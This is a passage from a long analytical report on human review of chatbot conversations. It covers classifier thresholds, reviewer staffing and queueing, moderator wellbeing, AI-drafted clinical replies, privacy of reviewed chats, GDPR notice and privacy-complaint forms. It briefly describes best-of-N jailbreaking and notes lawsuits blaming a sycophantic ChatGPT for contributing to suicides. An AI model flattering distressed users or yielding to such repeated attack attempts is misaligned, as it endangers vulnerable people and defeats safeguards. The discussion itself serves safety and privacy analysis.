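Mistaken reports can do harm beyond the arrest of an innocent person. A police visit may frighten someone in a mental health crisis or turn violent. People who fear being reported may also stop telling the chatbot about dangerous thoughts, as *Huxiu* warns, and it then cannot direct them to help. *Huxiu* compares this to the dilemma therapists have faced since the *Tarasoff* case in California, which established that they may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask more questions, OpenAI's reviewer has only the text. Nobody has measured how many ChatGPT users keep quiet for fear of being reported.

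OpenAI can set different thresholds for different responses. A second reviewer can look at a doubtful case without exposing the user to the police, and watching for new accounts harms a banned user much less than an arrest would. Both would have been reasonable in June 2025 even if a police report was not. After a referral, OpenAI could ask police what they found and compare that with its reviewers' risk assessments. This would help it estimate *q* for the people it reports, but it would still have to follow up a sample of unreported cases to learn whom it had missed.

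## What human review costs and how far it scales

The number of reviewers a chatbot company needs depends mostly on how many harmless messages its classifier flags. Suppose that users send 3 billion messages a day and that 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, or 30,000 in total. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 27,000 dangerous messages and about 3 million harmless ones. Reviewers receive about 3.03 million flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them are for dangerous messages.

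At three minutes per flag and 6.5 working hours per shift, the company needs about 23,300 reviewers on duty every day, or about 32,600 employees if each works five days a week. At $20 an hour, each review costs $1 and the yearly bill is about $1.1 billion.

With the same catch rate and a false alarm rate of 0.001%, there would be 57,000 flags a day, nearly half of them real, and about 440 reviewers could handle them. But the company can't get there just by raising the classifier's threshold, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer dangerous messages. Signal detection theory applies to classifiers as well as to people, and a classifier that catches 90% at a false alarm rate of 0.1% has a *d*′ of about 4.4. This is what happens when the company raises its threshold:

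| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers on duty | Dangerous messages missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 3.03 million | 0.9% | 23,300 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 322,000 | 7% | 2,500 | 7,700 |
| 0.001% | 54% | 46,000 | 35% | 360 | 13,700 |

To catch 90% with a false alarm rate of 0.001%, the company would need a classifier with a *d*′ of about 5.5.

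Each further dangerous message costs more to find. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the company spends about $14 on review for each dangerous message the classifier catches. Loosening the threshold to allow a rate of 0.1% catches another 4,700 a day but adds 2.7 million flags, so each extra dangerous message costs about $575. That may be worth paying if the message comes from someone planning a murder, but the company still has to find another 20,800 reviewers.

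Faster reviews would reduce the number of reviewers needed. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that social media moderators often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds. At 20 seconds per flag, 2,600 reviewers could clear the 3.03 million flags. However, OpenAI describes its reviewers as reading both the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, which nobody can do in 20 seconds when the conversation is long. A safer way to reduce the work is to combine all the flags from one user into a single case, since one conversation about suicide may trigger dozens.

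### Waiting times near full capacity

A company that hires just enough reviewers for the average day will have long queues. A reviewer who averages three minutes per case can clear 20 an hour. If 18 arrive in an average hour, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. Queues still build up because cases arrive in clusters, some take much longer than others, and reviewers cannot save idle time from quiet spells for the next rush.

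In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and handling times vary widely around their average. If a reviewer can clear *μ* cases an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

So the delay depends on spare capacity, which shrinks from two cases an hour to half a case as arrivals rise from 18 to 19.5 an hour. The model also gives the share of cases that take longer than any promised time.

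| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 17 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 19 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 19.5 | 2 hours | 61% |

A company with a one-hour target, like OpenAI's for Trusted Contact notices, could truthfully report that it decides cases in an hour on average while missing the target in more than a third of them. To decide 95% of cases within an hour, it would have to give each reviewer no more than 17 cases an hour, and 15% of the reviewer time it pays for would be idle.

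Spare capacity matters even more after a surge. If 30 cases an hour arrive for ten hours, a reviewer who handles 20 an hour ends up 100 cases behind. If arrivals then fall to 19 an hour, the backlog takes about 100 working hours to clear, compared with 20 hours if they fall to 15. If more than 20 an hour keep arriving, the backlog never clears.

Large teams decide cases faster than small ones at the same workload per reviewer. When ten reviewers share one queue of 190 cases an hour, the average time to a decision is about eight minutes, compared with an hour for one reviewer who receives 19 cases an hour, because whoever is free takes the next case. A company loses much of this advantage when it splits its reviewers into small groups by language or speciality.

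### OpenAI's small team

The Pulitzer Center investigation into OpenAI's reviewers describes a tiny group that must review millions of ChatGPT messages. Its main criticism is that the team reads the darkest chats too late to help. The queueing model predicts such delays when a team receives more cases than it can clear. OpenAI also calls the group that reviews threats to others "a small team".

A hypothetical team of 50, working at the same pace as before, could read 6,500 cases a day, or about one in every 460,000 messages. To stay within that limit, the company in the earlier example would have to set its threshold so high that the classifier caught only about a fifth of dangerous messages.

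A team can also look for the wrong things. When some users began to lose touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by *Khaleej Times*. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

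Adding such a category can overwhelm the reviewers even if the classifier is perfect. At OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.05%, 1.5 million of the 3 billion messages a day would show signs of suicidal thoughts, enough to occupy about 11,500 reviewers. The company therefore has to decide which people at risk will get a human reviewer, however accurate its classifier is.

OpenAI seems to want to keep its review team small. In its plans for encrypting chats, it proposes fully automated detection, with only serious misuse and critical risks reaching "a small, highly vetted team". It is also introducing restrictions that need no reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. This works immediately and at any scale, but it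 will frustrate some novelists who write about violence.

### Psychological harm and pay

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at or above a level associated with clinical depression. Earlier surveys found higher rates, 35% and 48%, but anyone could answer those online, so traumatised moderators may have been more likely to take part. Self-selection is less of a concern in Spence and DeMarco's survey because about four fifths of the moderators answered it.

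Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. That difference is large, given that the whole group averaged 10.7 and the depression cutoff is 13. It doesn't prove that the material caused the distress, since people who are already unwell may find more of what they see distressing.

Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but were not significantly less distressed overall. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. An employer can address that worry, for example by keeping counsellors' records away from managers.

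Only about 29% of these moderators saw distressing content every day. Most reviewers of flagged chatbot conversations probably do, and they see more of it when the queue is better targeted. In the earlier example, about one of the 130 cases a reviewer handles each day is dangerous at the loosest threshold, compared with about 46 at the strictest. The company needs far fewer reviewers at the strictest threshold, but each spends about a third of the day on dangerous cases. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which compares moderators with people who test AI systems for harms, describes how moderators naturally become desensitised, which helps them cope. Desensitisation could also affect their decisions, because someone who has read dozens of threats in a day may take the next one less seriously.

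Low pay makes large review teams affordable. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported on the pay of outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. At $2 an hour, a three-minute review costs ten cents instead of a dollar, and the yearly bill in the earlier example falls from $1.1 billion to about $110 million. The Kenyan workers' job was closer to labelling than to safety review, but a company can outsource both kinds of work.

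Outsourcing also makes it harder to know who is reviewing outputs and whether they are using AI to do it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media into contractors who reviewed AI outputs on OpenAI-related projects. Some lost their jobs or their places on projects for using AI tools to do the work despite explicit bans. If safety reviewers did the same, a company could pay for human review but get the output of a second model, which might miss the same problems as the first.

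### Languages and night shifts

A threat in Norwegian needs a reviewer who reads Norwegian, and it may arrive at three in the morning. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes more than five people working 32.5 hours each. Doing this for fifty languages would take about 260 reviewers, even if some of the languages had almost no cases.

Each of these reviewers would also work alone, without a shared queue. A company can give its reviewers machine translations instead, which may be good enough for a plain threat but can lose slang or irony.

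Research on moderation reveals little about these problems because so much of it is in English. Most of the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed live in Asia, but all are proficient in English. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google tested AI help for reviewers only on English comments, although they note that decisions can depend on regional languages, cultures and memes.

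### The time doctors spend checking drafts

Hospitals have been more careful than chatbot companies in measuring how long it takes to check a model's work. Much of their evidence comes from AI-drafted replies to patients, like those in Biro's simulation.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system for *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They kept 144,000 for training and tested models on about 700 examples. A separate model compared each draft reply with a reply a clinician had written, and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete; no clinician edited the drafts.

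The best drafts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 100 partly synthesised messages, would have reduced editing by about 26%. They contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of their text was wanted. Small models trained for the task would have reduced editing by about 14% on 300 real messages. The models often gave advice where a clinician would have asked a question. Without special prompting or training, the small models asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, whereas clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

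Newer models may do better, but there seems to be a limit to how much editing a draft can save. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%, because clinicians disagree about what to write.

Less editing doesn't necessarily take less time. The study's measure counts deletions and additions equally, though deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that drafts save his colleagues about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that changing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting from scratch. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians have to change less than 30% of the text, and the best models in the study were still far from that.

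In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), New York University researchers analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Replies went out 6.76% faster, although they took slightly more steps. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but cautions that reviewing drafts may offset it.

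That could easily happen, because the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. It therefore wrote four unneeded drafts for each message that a clinician answered. If the saving applies only to answered messages, glancing at each unneeded draft for five seconds would cancel the 20-second saving.

Other hospitals found that AI-drafted replies saved no time. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, found that they spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, a pilot at Stanford, also found no time savings, but clinicians reported a lighter task load and less emotional exhaustion. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it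 takes as long. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies.

Clinicians can save time by checking drafts less carefully, as the physicians in Biro's study presumably did when they sent flawed drafts unedited. A hospital that measures only speed would count that saved time as a success.

### AI help for the reviewer

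Thomas and colleagues tried a different kind of help for reviewers at Google who assess users' reports of harmful content. For two weeks, a language model highlighted the words in each item that might break a rule. The reviewers' catch rate rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, compared with their previous two weeks. They took about as long as before, so the highlighting did not let them handle more cases.

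The result is promising, but the test was simple. The reviewers had volunteered, and each period covered only about 500 items. No second group worked unaided at the same time, so some of the improvement could have come from easier items that fortnight or from reviewers knowing they were in an experiment. Highlighting can also cause errors. Thomas and colleagues warn that it may bias reviewers towards the model's output, and a reviewer who reads only the highlighted words may miss a threat elsewhere in the text.

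A model can instead check decisions after a human has made them. Thomas and colleagues had a model make 80,000 decisions about 50,000 comments, checking the harmless ones against each of four policies, and its decisions differed from the earlier human ones 7.4% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 400 of these disagreements. Depending on the type of content, they agreed with the human in 43% to 52% of cases and with the model in 34% to 49%, and could not decide the rest without more context. So a company that sent only the disagreements to another reviewer would add about 7% to its workload and could correct many mistakes, but it would miss those that the human and the model both made.

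### Letting software shorten the queue

To handle more cases with the same staff, a company has to filter some cases out before they reach reviewers. Thomas and colleagues tested a model for this on 2,700 items from the Google queue, where about 90% of users' reports turn out to be unfounded. The model ran for 30 days without affecting any decisions. It could have removed 41.5% of the queue while passing on 95.1% of the real violations to reviewers.

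Out of 1,000 such reports, about 100 are justified. The filter would dismiss 415 of the 1,000, including about five justified reports that no reviewer would see. A human reviewer may also wrongly dismiss a report, but another person can notice that mistake when checking the file, while a filter's mistake is found only if somebody looks for it.

In simulation, on test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, the filter removed 85% to 99% of the harmless ones. In the live queue, it would have removed only about 46% of them while catching about the same share of harmful comments. The comparison isn't exact because the live test used one simplified prompt to cover more than 20 policies, but a company that planned its staffing from the simulation would have hired far too few reviewers. The study used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and current models should be able to filter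 more.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. According to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), OpenAI estimated from images uploaded to ChatGPT that the tool could cut the number needing human review by 48% while finding nearly as many abuse images. The share of reviewed images that show abuse would roughly double. The tool would mainly spare reviewers harmless images, so as a group they would still see almost as many abuse images as before.

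Other tools search whole conversations. Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) tested one that uses a language model, *SafetyScan*, on 37 transcripts of an AI counselling young adults about hazardous drinking, none of which contained anything of concern. They copied each transcript and inserted one worrying statement into the copy, such as a mention of suicide or an invented detail about the client's past. SafetyScan found 34 of the 37 statements and flagged none of the originals. It missed two inappropriate remarks by the counsellor and one unsupported treatment recommendation.

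SafetyScan's 92% catch rate is impressive, though inserted statements may stand out more than real ones. SafetyScan also raised no false alarms, but 37 clean transcripts are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 8%. Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations and 100 of them contain a problem. SafetyScan would find about 92 of those, but reviewers might also have to read anywhere from almost none to about 8,000 harmless conversations.

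### Junior and senior reviewers

A company can also reserve its most experienced reviewers for the hardest cases. Suppose junior reviewers spend one minute on each of the 3.03 million flags and pass 5% of them to specialists, who spend 20 minutes on each. The average is then two minutes per flag, so the company needs about 15,500 people on duty instead of 23,300. Half of them would have to be specialists, who are harder to recruit. If the juniors passed on 10%, the average would be three minutes and the company would need about 23,300 people again.

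Specialists see only the cases that juniors pass on, so if juniors recognise 80% of the dangerous cases and specialists recognise 90% of those they receive, the team catches 72%. The juniors' decision is in some ways harder, because they have a minute to notice that something may be wrong. It would make sense to let them pass on cases they merely find odd, but each extra percentage point of cases passed on requires about 1,550 more specialists.

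### Random audits

Filters and junior reviewers both make mistakes that nobody notices. The simplest way to estimate how many is to read a random sample of the cases they dismissed, which works well when the mistakes are fairly common. About 1.2% of the reports that the Google filter would dismiss are justified, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 of these. Reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours at three minutes each. The auditor will miss some violations too, and one who recognises only 60% of them would find about seven and overestimate the filter's accuracy.

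Random audits of unflagged messages rarely find the dangerous ones that the classifier missed. At the loosest threshold in the earlier example, the classifier misses 3,000 dangerous messages a day among nearly 3 billion unflagged ones, or about one in a million. An auditor who read 10,000 unflagged messages would have a 1% chance of finding one. To find one on average, the company would have to pay for 50,000 hours of reading.

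The company can better estimate the total number of dangerous messages its classifier missed by sampling heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common, and correcting for the uneven sampling. But such a sample contains few of the dangerous messages that the classifier scored as completely harmless. The company is more likely to hear about those from a user, a relative or the police.

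## What human review does to users' privacy

An auditor might have to read a million harmless messages, many of them private, to find one dangerous message that a classifier missed. Reviewing flagged conversations also exposes private messages, though fewer of them. A reviewer who opens a chat to judge a suicide risk may also learn about the user's illness, debts or affair, and about anyone else the user mentions. If the flag was a false alarm, the user loses some privacy without making anyone safer.

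A stricter threshold for flagging chats sends fewer harmless ones to reviewers, which protects users' privacy and lowers the cost of review, but it also causes the classifier to miss more dangerous chats.

### Project Lily

Companies also have people read chats for reasons other than safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article published in September, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Leaked internal documents show that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter and agree with users less, and to stop presenting itself as human.

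The contractors may see a whole conversation. They don't see usernames, but Constantin reports that they can see, above the prompt, a summary of ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. The summary sometimes reveals what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live.

OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, Anthropic says it first removes account identifiers and includes only users who have turned on the relevant setting.

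Cox saw real prompts as well as documents, so people OpenAI had not authorised had already seen some users' words. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

### Safety review and model improvement

Most of the reasons for safety review do not apply to Project Lily. A reviewer judging a threat has to read that particular conversation, because no other conversation can reveal what this user plans to do, and the decision may protect the user or a potential victim. The ratings that contractors give for Project Lily don't protect either of them, and the contractors could do much the same job with chats from volunteers.

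However, improving a model can also make people safer. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame a sycophantic version of ChatGPT for contributing to suicides. Contractors who make the model less sycophantic might protect more people than reviewers who open flagged chats one at a time. Volunteers may also be a poor substitute for ordinary users. Someone who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to sign up, and people who know a stranger will read their messages may write differently.

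This is a good reason to study some real conversations, but a weak reason to include everyone who hasn't changed a setting. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million users agreed to take part, OpenAI would have 9 million volunteers. Five hundred contractors each reading 130 chats a day would need more than four months to read one chat from every volunteer. To learn how people write in a crisis, the company could reuse conversations that safety reviewers have already opened, which would at least expose fewer new people.

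### What the companies tell users

All three large chatbot companies now disclose that people may read chats. OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, providing support and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers both improvement and safety. In Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company says that only a small number of staff involved in training can see the chats it uses for model improvement. Its retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

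The table covers consumer accounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read chats for model improvement | Authorised staff and service providers | A small number of staff involved in training | Reviewers, including service providers' staff |
| How long the company keeps chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; longer if de-identified, or for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years, de-identified, for training; up to 2 years if flagged | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to 3 years once reviewed, even if the user deletes them |
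| What opting out stops | Use of new chats to improve models | Use of old and new chats in future training | Review of future chats to improve services |
| What continues | Access for abuse, support and legal reasons | Use of flagged chats for safety work | Review for safety |

Users can opt out of having their data used to improve models, but they can't opt out of safety review. That is reasonable, since someone planning an attack would be especially likely to opt out.

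Giving feedback can undo part of the opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. With feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them. A user who clicks thumbs down because the chatbot responded badly to a painful disclosure may therefore be giving the company that disclosure too.

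Users' privacy also depends on the default setting. OpenAI uses consumer chats for training unless the user opts out. Anthropic's notice on model training refers to users who have "opted into" this use, whereas its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows training "unless you opt out".

OpenAI and Google both warn users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Someone who doesn't want a reviewer to see their suicidal thoughts cannot follow that advice and still ask the model for help with them.

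### Removing names

OpenAI's main tool for hiding users' identities is Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details in text so that software can replace them with labels. It covers eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test, the filter found 98% of the details it was supposed to mask.

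If it did equally well on real chats and its misses were independent, a chat with 10 such details would still have an 18% chance of reaching the reviewer with at least one left in, and a chat with 30 would have a 45% chance. The version OpenAI uses internally has had further training, so its catch rate may differ.

Some people are also more exposed than others. Uncommon names identify people most easily, but according to the filter's model card, which FriendliAI reproduces, the filter can miss them and may also do worse on non-English text.

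Even a perfect filter would leave clues to a user's identity in the surrounding text. None of the eight categories covers a person's illness, job or family, and according to the model card, the filter often preserves such context by design. In a hypothetical town of 200,000 people where 1 in 1,000 is a midwife, 1 in 50 has twins and 1 in 20 divorced this year, the expected number of people who match all three is 0.2 if these facts are unrelated. A user who mentions all of them is therefore probably the only match in town, and a neighbour could recognise her without seeing her name. Staab's experiment showed that language models can also infer personal traits from ordinary posts, so a reader who doesn't know her could use a chatbot to help identify her.

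OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and that human review remains important in sensitive fields such as medicine. But to find what the filter missed, someone has to read the private text. OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* not to try to re-identify people from de-identified data unless the law requires it, but a contractor could still recognise someone they know by accident.

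Removing identifiers can also reduce users' control over their data. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, so it cannot delete the reviewed copies when the user clears their history, because it no longer knows whose they are.

Contractors who rate replies never need to identify anyone, so the company can permanently break the link between the conversations they read and users' accounts. For safety review, the company needs to keep that link so that it can notify a trusted contact or the police about a user. It could show the reviewer only a case number with the conversation, and let a second employee look up the account only if the reviewer decides to act.

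### Excerpts, logs and deletion

A company can show reviewers only the flagged message and a few lines around it. This keeps much of the user's life private, but reviewers may not see that an apparent threat is part of a story the user is writing. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer made a similar objection when investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. As a compromise, reviewers can start with the excerpt and open more of the conversation if they give a reason. Contractors improving a model often need less text, since they can judge whether an answer about tax is clear by reading only the question and the answer. Sycophancy is harder to judge from a single exchange because it can build up over a long conversation.

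Access logs record who opened which data. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress, for data from certain business customers. Logs discourage staff from looking up an ex-partner's chats and help catch those who do. They are less useful against someone who is allowed to read a chat and then photographs the screen, because the log shows only routine access.

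Deleting chats quickly limits what a later leak can expose, but it also removes evidence. Anthropic points out that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Thirty days of records may be enough to detect such an attack, but not to connect conversations months apart, as OpenAI would have had to do in the Tumbler Ridge case.

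The exceptions to deletion also affect innocent users. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years. If fewer than 1% of flags are right, as in the earlier staffing example, and no one clears the mistaken ones, nearly all the chats kept for the longer period are harmless.

Large businesses have obtained better terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring organisations that used its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, even if it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. Anthropic then announced, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a system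 that monitors for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Customers can also decide who reviews flagged activity, according to Willing. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

This arrangement would not work for an individual account, because a user who controlled the only copy could delete the evidence. It also doesn't give employees much privacy from their employer. A colleague who reviews a flagged chat is far more likely than an outside contractor to recognise the person who wrote it.

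### Patterns without transcripts

A company can learn a lot about how people use its chatbot without letting staff read individual chats. In aggregate analysis, a model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users. For each remaining group, staff see a description, such as "people asking how to dispute a rent increase", and a count. Anthropic presented one such tool, Clio, in 2024. Anthropic also uses methods derived from its privacy-preserving tools to filter or obscure sensitive data in chats that people read to improve its models.

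Aggregate analysis could replace some of the reading of user conversations that companies do to improve their models. It can show, for example, that ChatGPT gives flattering replies to thousands of people who describe a business idea, and engineers can then write test conversations on that theme. It may reveal less about why a reply went wrong, because a summary can leave out the sentence that caused the problem.

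Reviewing users in groups is a poor substitute for reviewing an individual at risk. A system that hides groups of fewer than 50 users will hide a group of 30 people who are each planning a shooting. Lowering the minimum to 5 would reveal them, but it would also reveal small groups of harmless people with unusual problems. Once staff see a worrying group, they still have to open its conversations to find out who needs help.

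The group descriptions can also reveal private information about members. If one group consists of patients at a named clinic who are asking about HIV treatment, anyone who knows that a friend is in the group learns the friend's diagnosis, however large the group is. The company therefore has to check both the size of each group and what its description reveals.

### Notice and lawful basis in Europe

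The GDPR requires a company to tell people, when it collects their data, what it will use the data for and what kinds of recipients will get it. Hiding people's names from contractors does not by itself remove this duty. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency had replaced the names on people's comments with codes and sent the comments to a consultancy without having told the people that it would. The EU's highest court held that the duty to inform applies at collection and depends on whether the agency could identify the people, even if the consultancy could not.

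The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which has a very similar rule. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote them.

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer until after the article was published, when it pointed to a help page. One person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. OpenAI's current help page is clear enough for anyone who finds it, but the GDPR also requires notice to be easily accessible. Google does better, because it mentions human reviewers in the Gemini privacy notice itself.

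A company that tells users about human review still needs a legal basis for it. Google relies mainly on "legitimate interests", both for safety and for improving its services, though it asks for consent before using audio and live recordings for improvement. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to show that it needs the data for its purpose and that users' rights don't outweigh its interests. Safety review should pass this test more easily than Project Lily, because reviewers have to read a threat to assess it, whereas OpenAI could recruit volunteers to improve its model.

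The GDPR's existing test still applies, but it may change. The campaign group noyb says that a leaked negotiating proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sexuality, and legitimate interests alone do not justify using it. This also complicates safety review, because a conversation about suicide is usually about health. Explicit consent is one solution, but users can consent only for themselves. The tenant can read the privacy notice and change his settings, but his landlord cannot, and she may never learn that a contractor has read the false accusation against her.

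## How a privacy report is handled, from complaint to repair

Suppose the landlord lives in the EU and has no account with any chatbot company. Her tenant shows her a chatbot's answer that gives her correct home address. She has a violent former partner who could ask the same question, so she wants the company to stop the chatbot from answering it. She has to find a form, prove who she is and supply evidence. The company then has to reproduce the answer, judge how urgent the case is, decide, repair the fault and reply.

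### Finding the form

Microsoft's *Pattern 15C*, a design guide for AI products, recommends a reporting control on every output, which can be a flag, a list of reasons or a text box. Putting the control beside the answer avoids a pitfall Microsoft lists, that people can't tell which output they are giving feedback on. But the answer is on the tenant's screen, so the landlord can't use the control. She needs a public web page that she can find with a search engine and open without logging in.

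A Gemini user can choose "Report legal issue" below a response, and people with a legal right to object or to have inaccurate data corrected can submit a request through Google's Help Center.

Meta's form is harder to reach. Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, says getting to it takes nine steps and three pop-ups. He has a commercial interest in the complaint because his site, Redact, offers a tool for deleting old posts, but anyone can check the route. The form has a single box to tick, which Comparitech quotes as covering concerns about "my personal information from third parties" in a response from Meta's AI. According to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*, an earlier version also had options for access, correction and deletion, and did not require a Facebook login.

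Meta has another form for objecting to a specific use of someone's data, so the landlord could easily pick the wrong one. With a single entry point, she wouldn't have to choose, but Meta's staff would have to sort the requests.

Even a public form may be hard to find. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, cites a student's review of forms for reporting intimate images. The review found that ads for paid services can push these forms down the search results.

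### What five companies ask and promise

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* allows requests from people without an account, which the landlord needs. Anthropic also invites people to write in if Claude's answers contain their personal data.

With xAI's Grok, the way to report a privacy problem depends on where the answer appears. Grok posts some replies publicly on X, where users can flag intimate images under an American law, the Take It Down Act, according to Indicator. That option doesn't cover a home address. X also has rules against posting private addresses, but they don't apply to a private Grok chat because nothing has been posted, so the landlord would have to send xAI a request under the GDPR.

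| Company | Who may report | What the company asks for | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone, or an authorised representative | The personal details shown, chat links, reasons, proof of identity, contact email | Case-by-case review, with no date |
| Anthropic | Anyone, or an authorised representative | Name, email, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt or web addresses; sometimes proof of identity | A response within a month under the GDPR, or up to three for complex or multiple requests |
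| Google | People with a right to object or to correction | A Help Center request, or a report below the response | A way to exercise those rights, with no date |
| Meta, according to Saltman | People whose information appears in an AI response | Personal details and any evidence | Review "consistent with your local laws" |
| xAI, for Grok's posts on X, according to Indicator | X users reporting intimate images | A flag under "Private or non consensual content" | Removal within 48 hours, as the law requires |

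Anthropic recently made its commitment clearer by publishing a deadline. Its *Notice On Model Training* (2024) promised only "all reasonable efforts". The GDPR bound the company then too, but a complainant can more easily hold it to a published deadline.

Meta says it doesn't let people access, correct or delete third-party information used to develop its AI, because it doesn't store the information in a way that identifies whose it is. That may excuse Meta from finding the landlord's address in the training data, but it is a poor reason not to block an answer, because she can tell Meta exactly what the answer contains.

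### Proving who she is

OpenAI requires proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID, which prevents people from misusing the form against others. Without this check, a rival could pose as a surgeon and have accurate information about her work removed. But a woman who complains that her address was exposed has to send the company a document that may show her address, date of birth and photograph, all of which could be exposed in a later leak.

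How strictly a company checks a requester's identity should depend on what an impostor could gain. Someone who poses as the landlord to stop a chatbot from giving out her home address does little harm, but an impostor who requests a copy of everything the company holds about her could learn the address. The GDPR allows a company to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, but it does not require an ID for every request.

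A company could therefore block a private address after confirming an email address and looking at a screenshot, and keep stricter checks for requests to see data or remove information of public interest. If the company needs an ID, it can let the landlord cover unneeded details, and it can delete the copy afterwards. Looser checks will let some false requests through, so staff must be able to undo a block.

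### Supplying evidence

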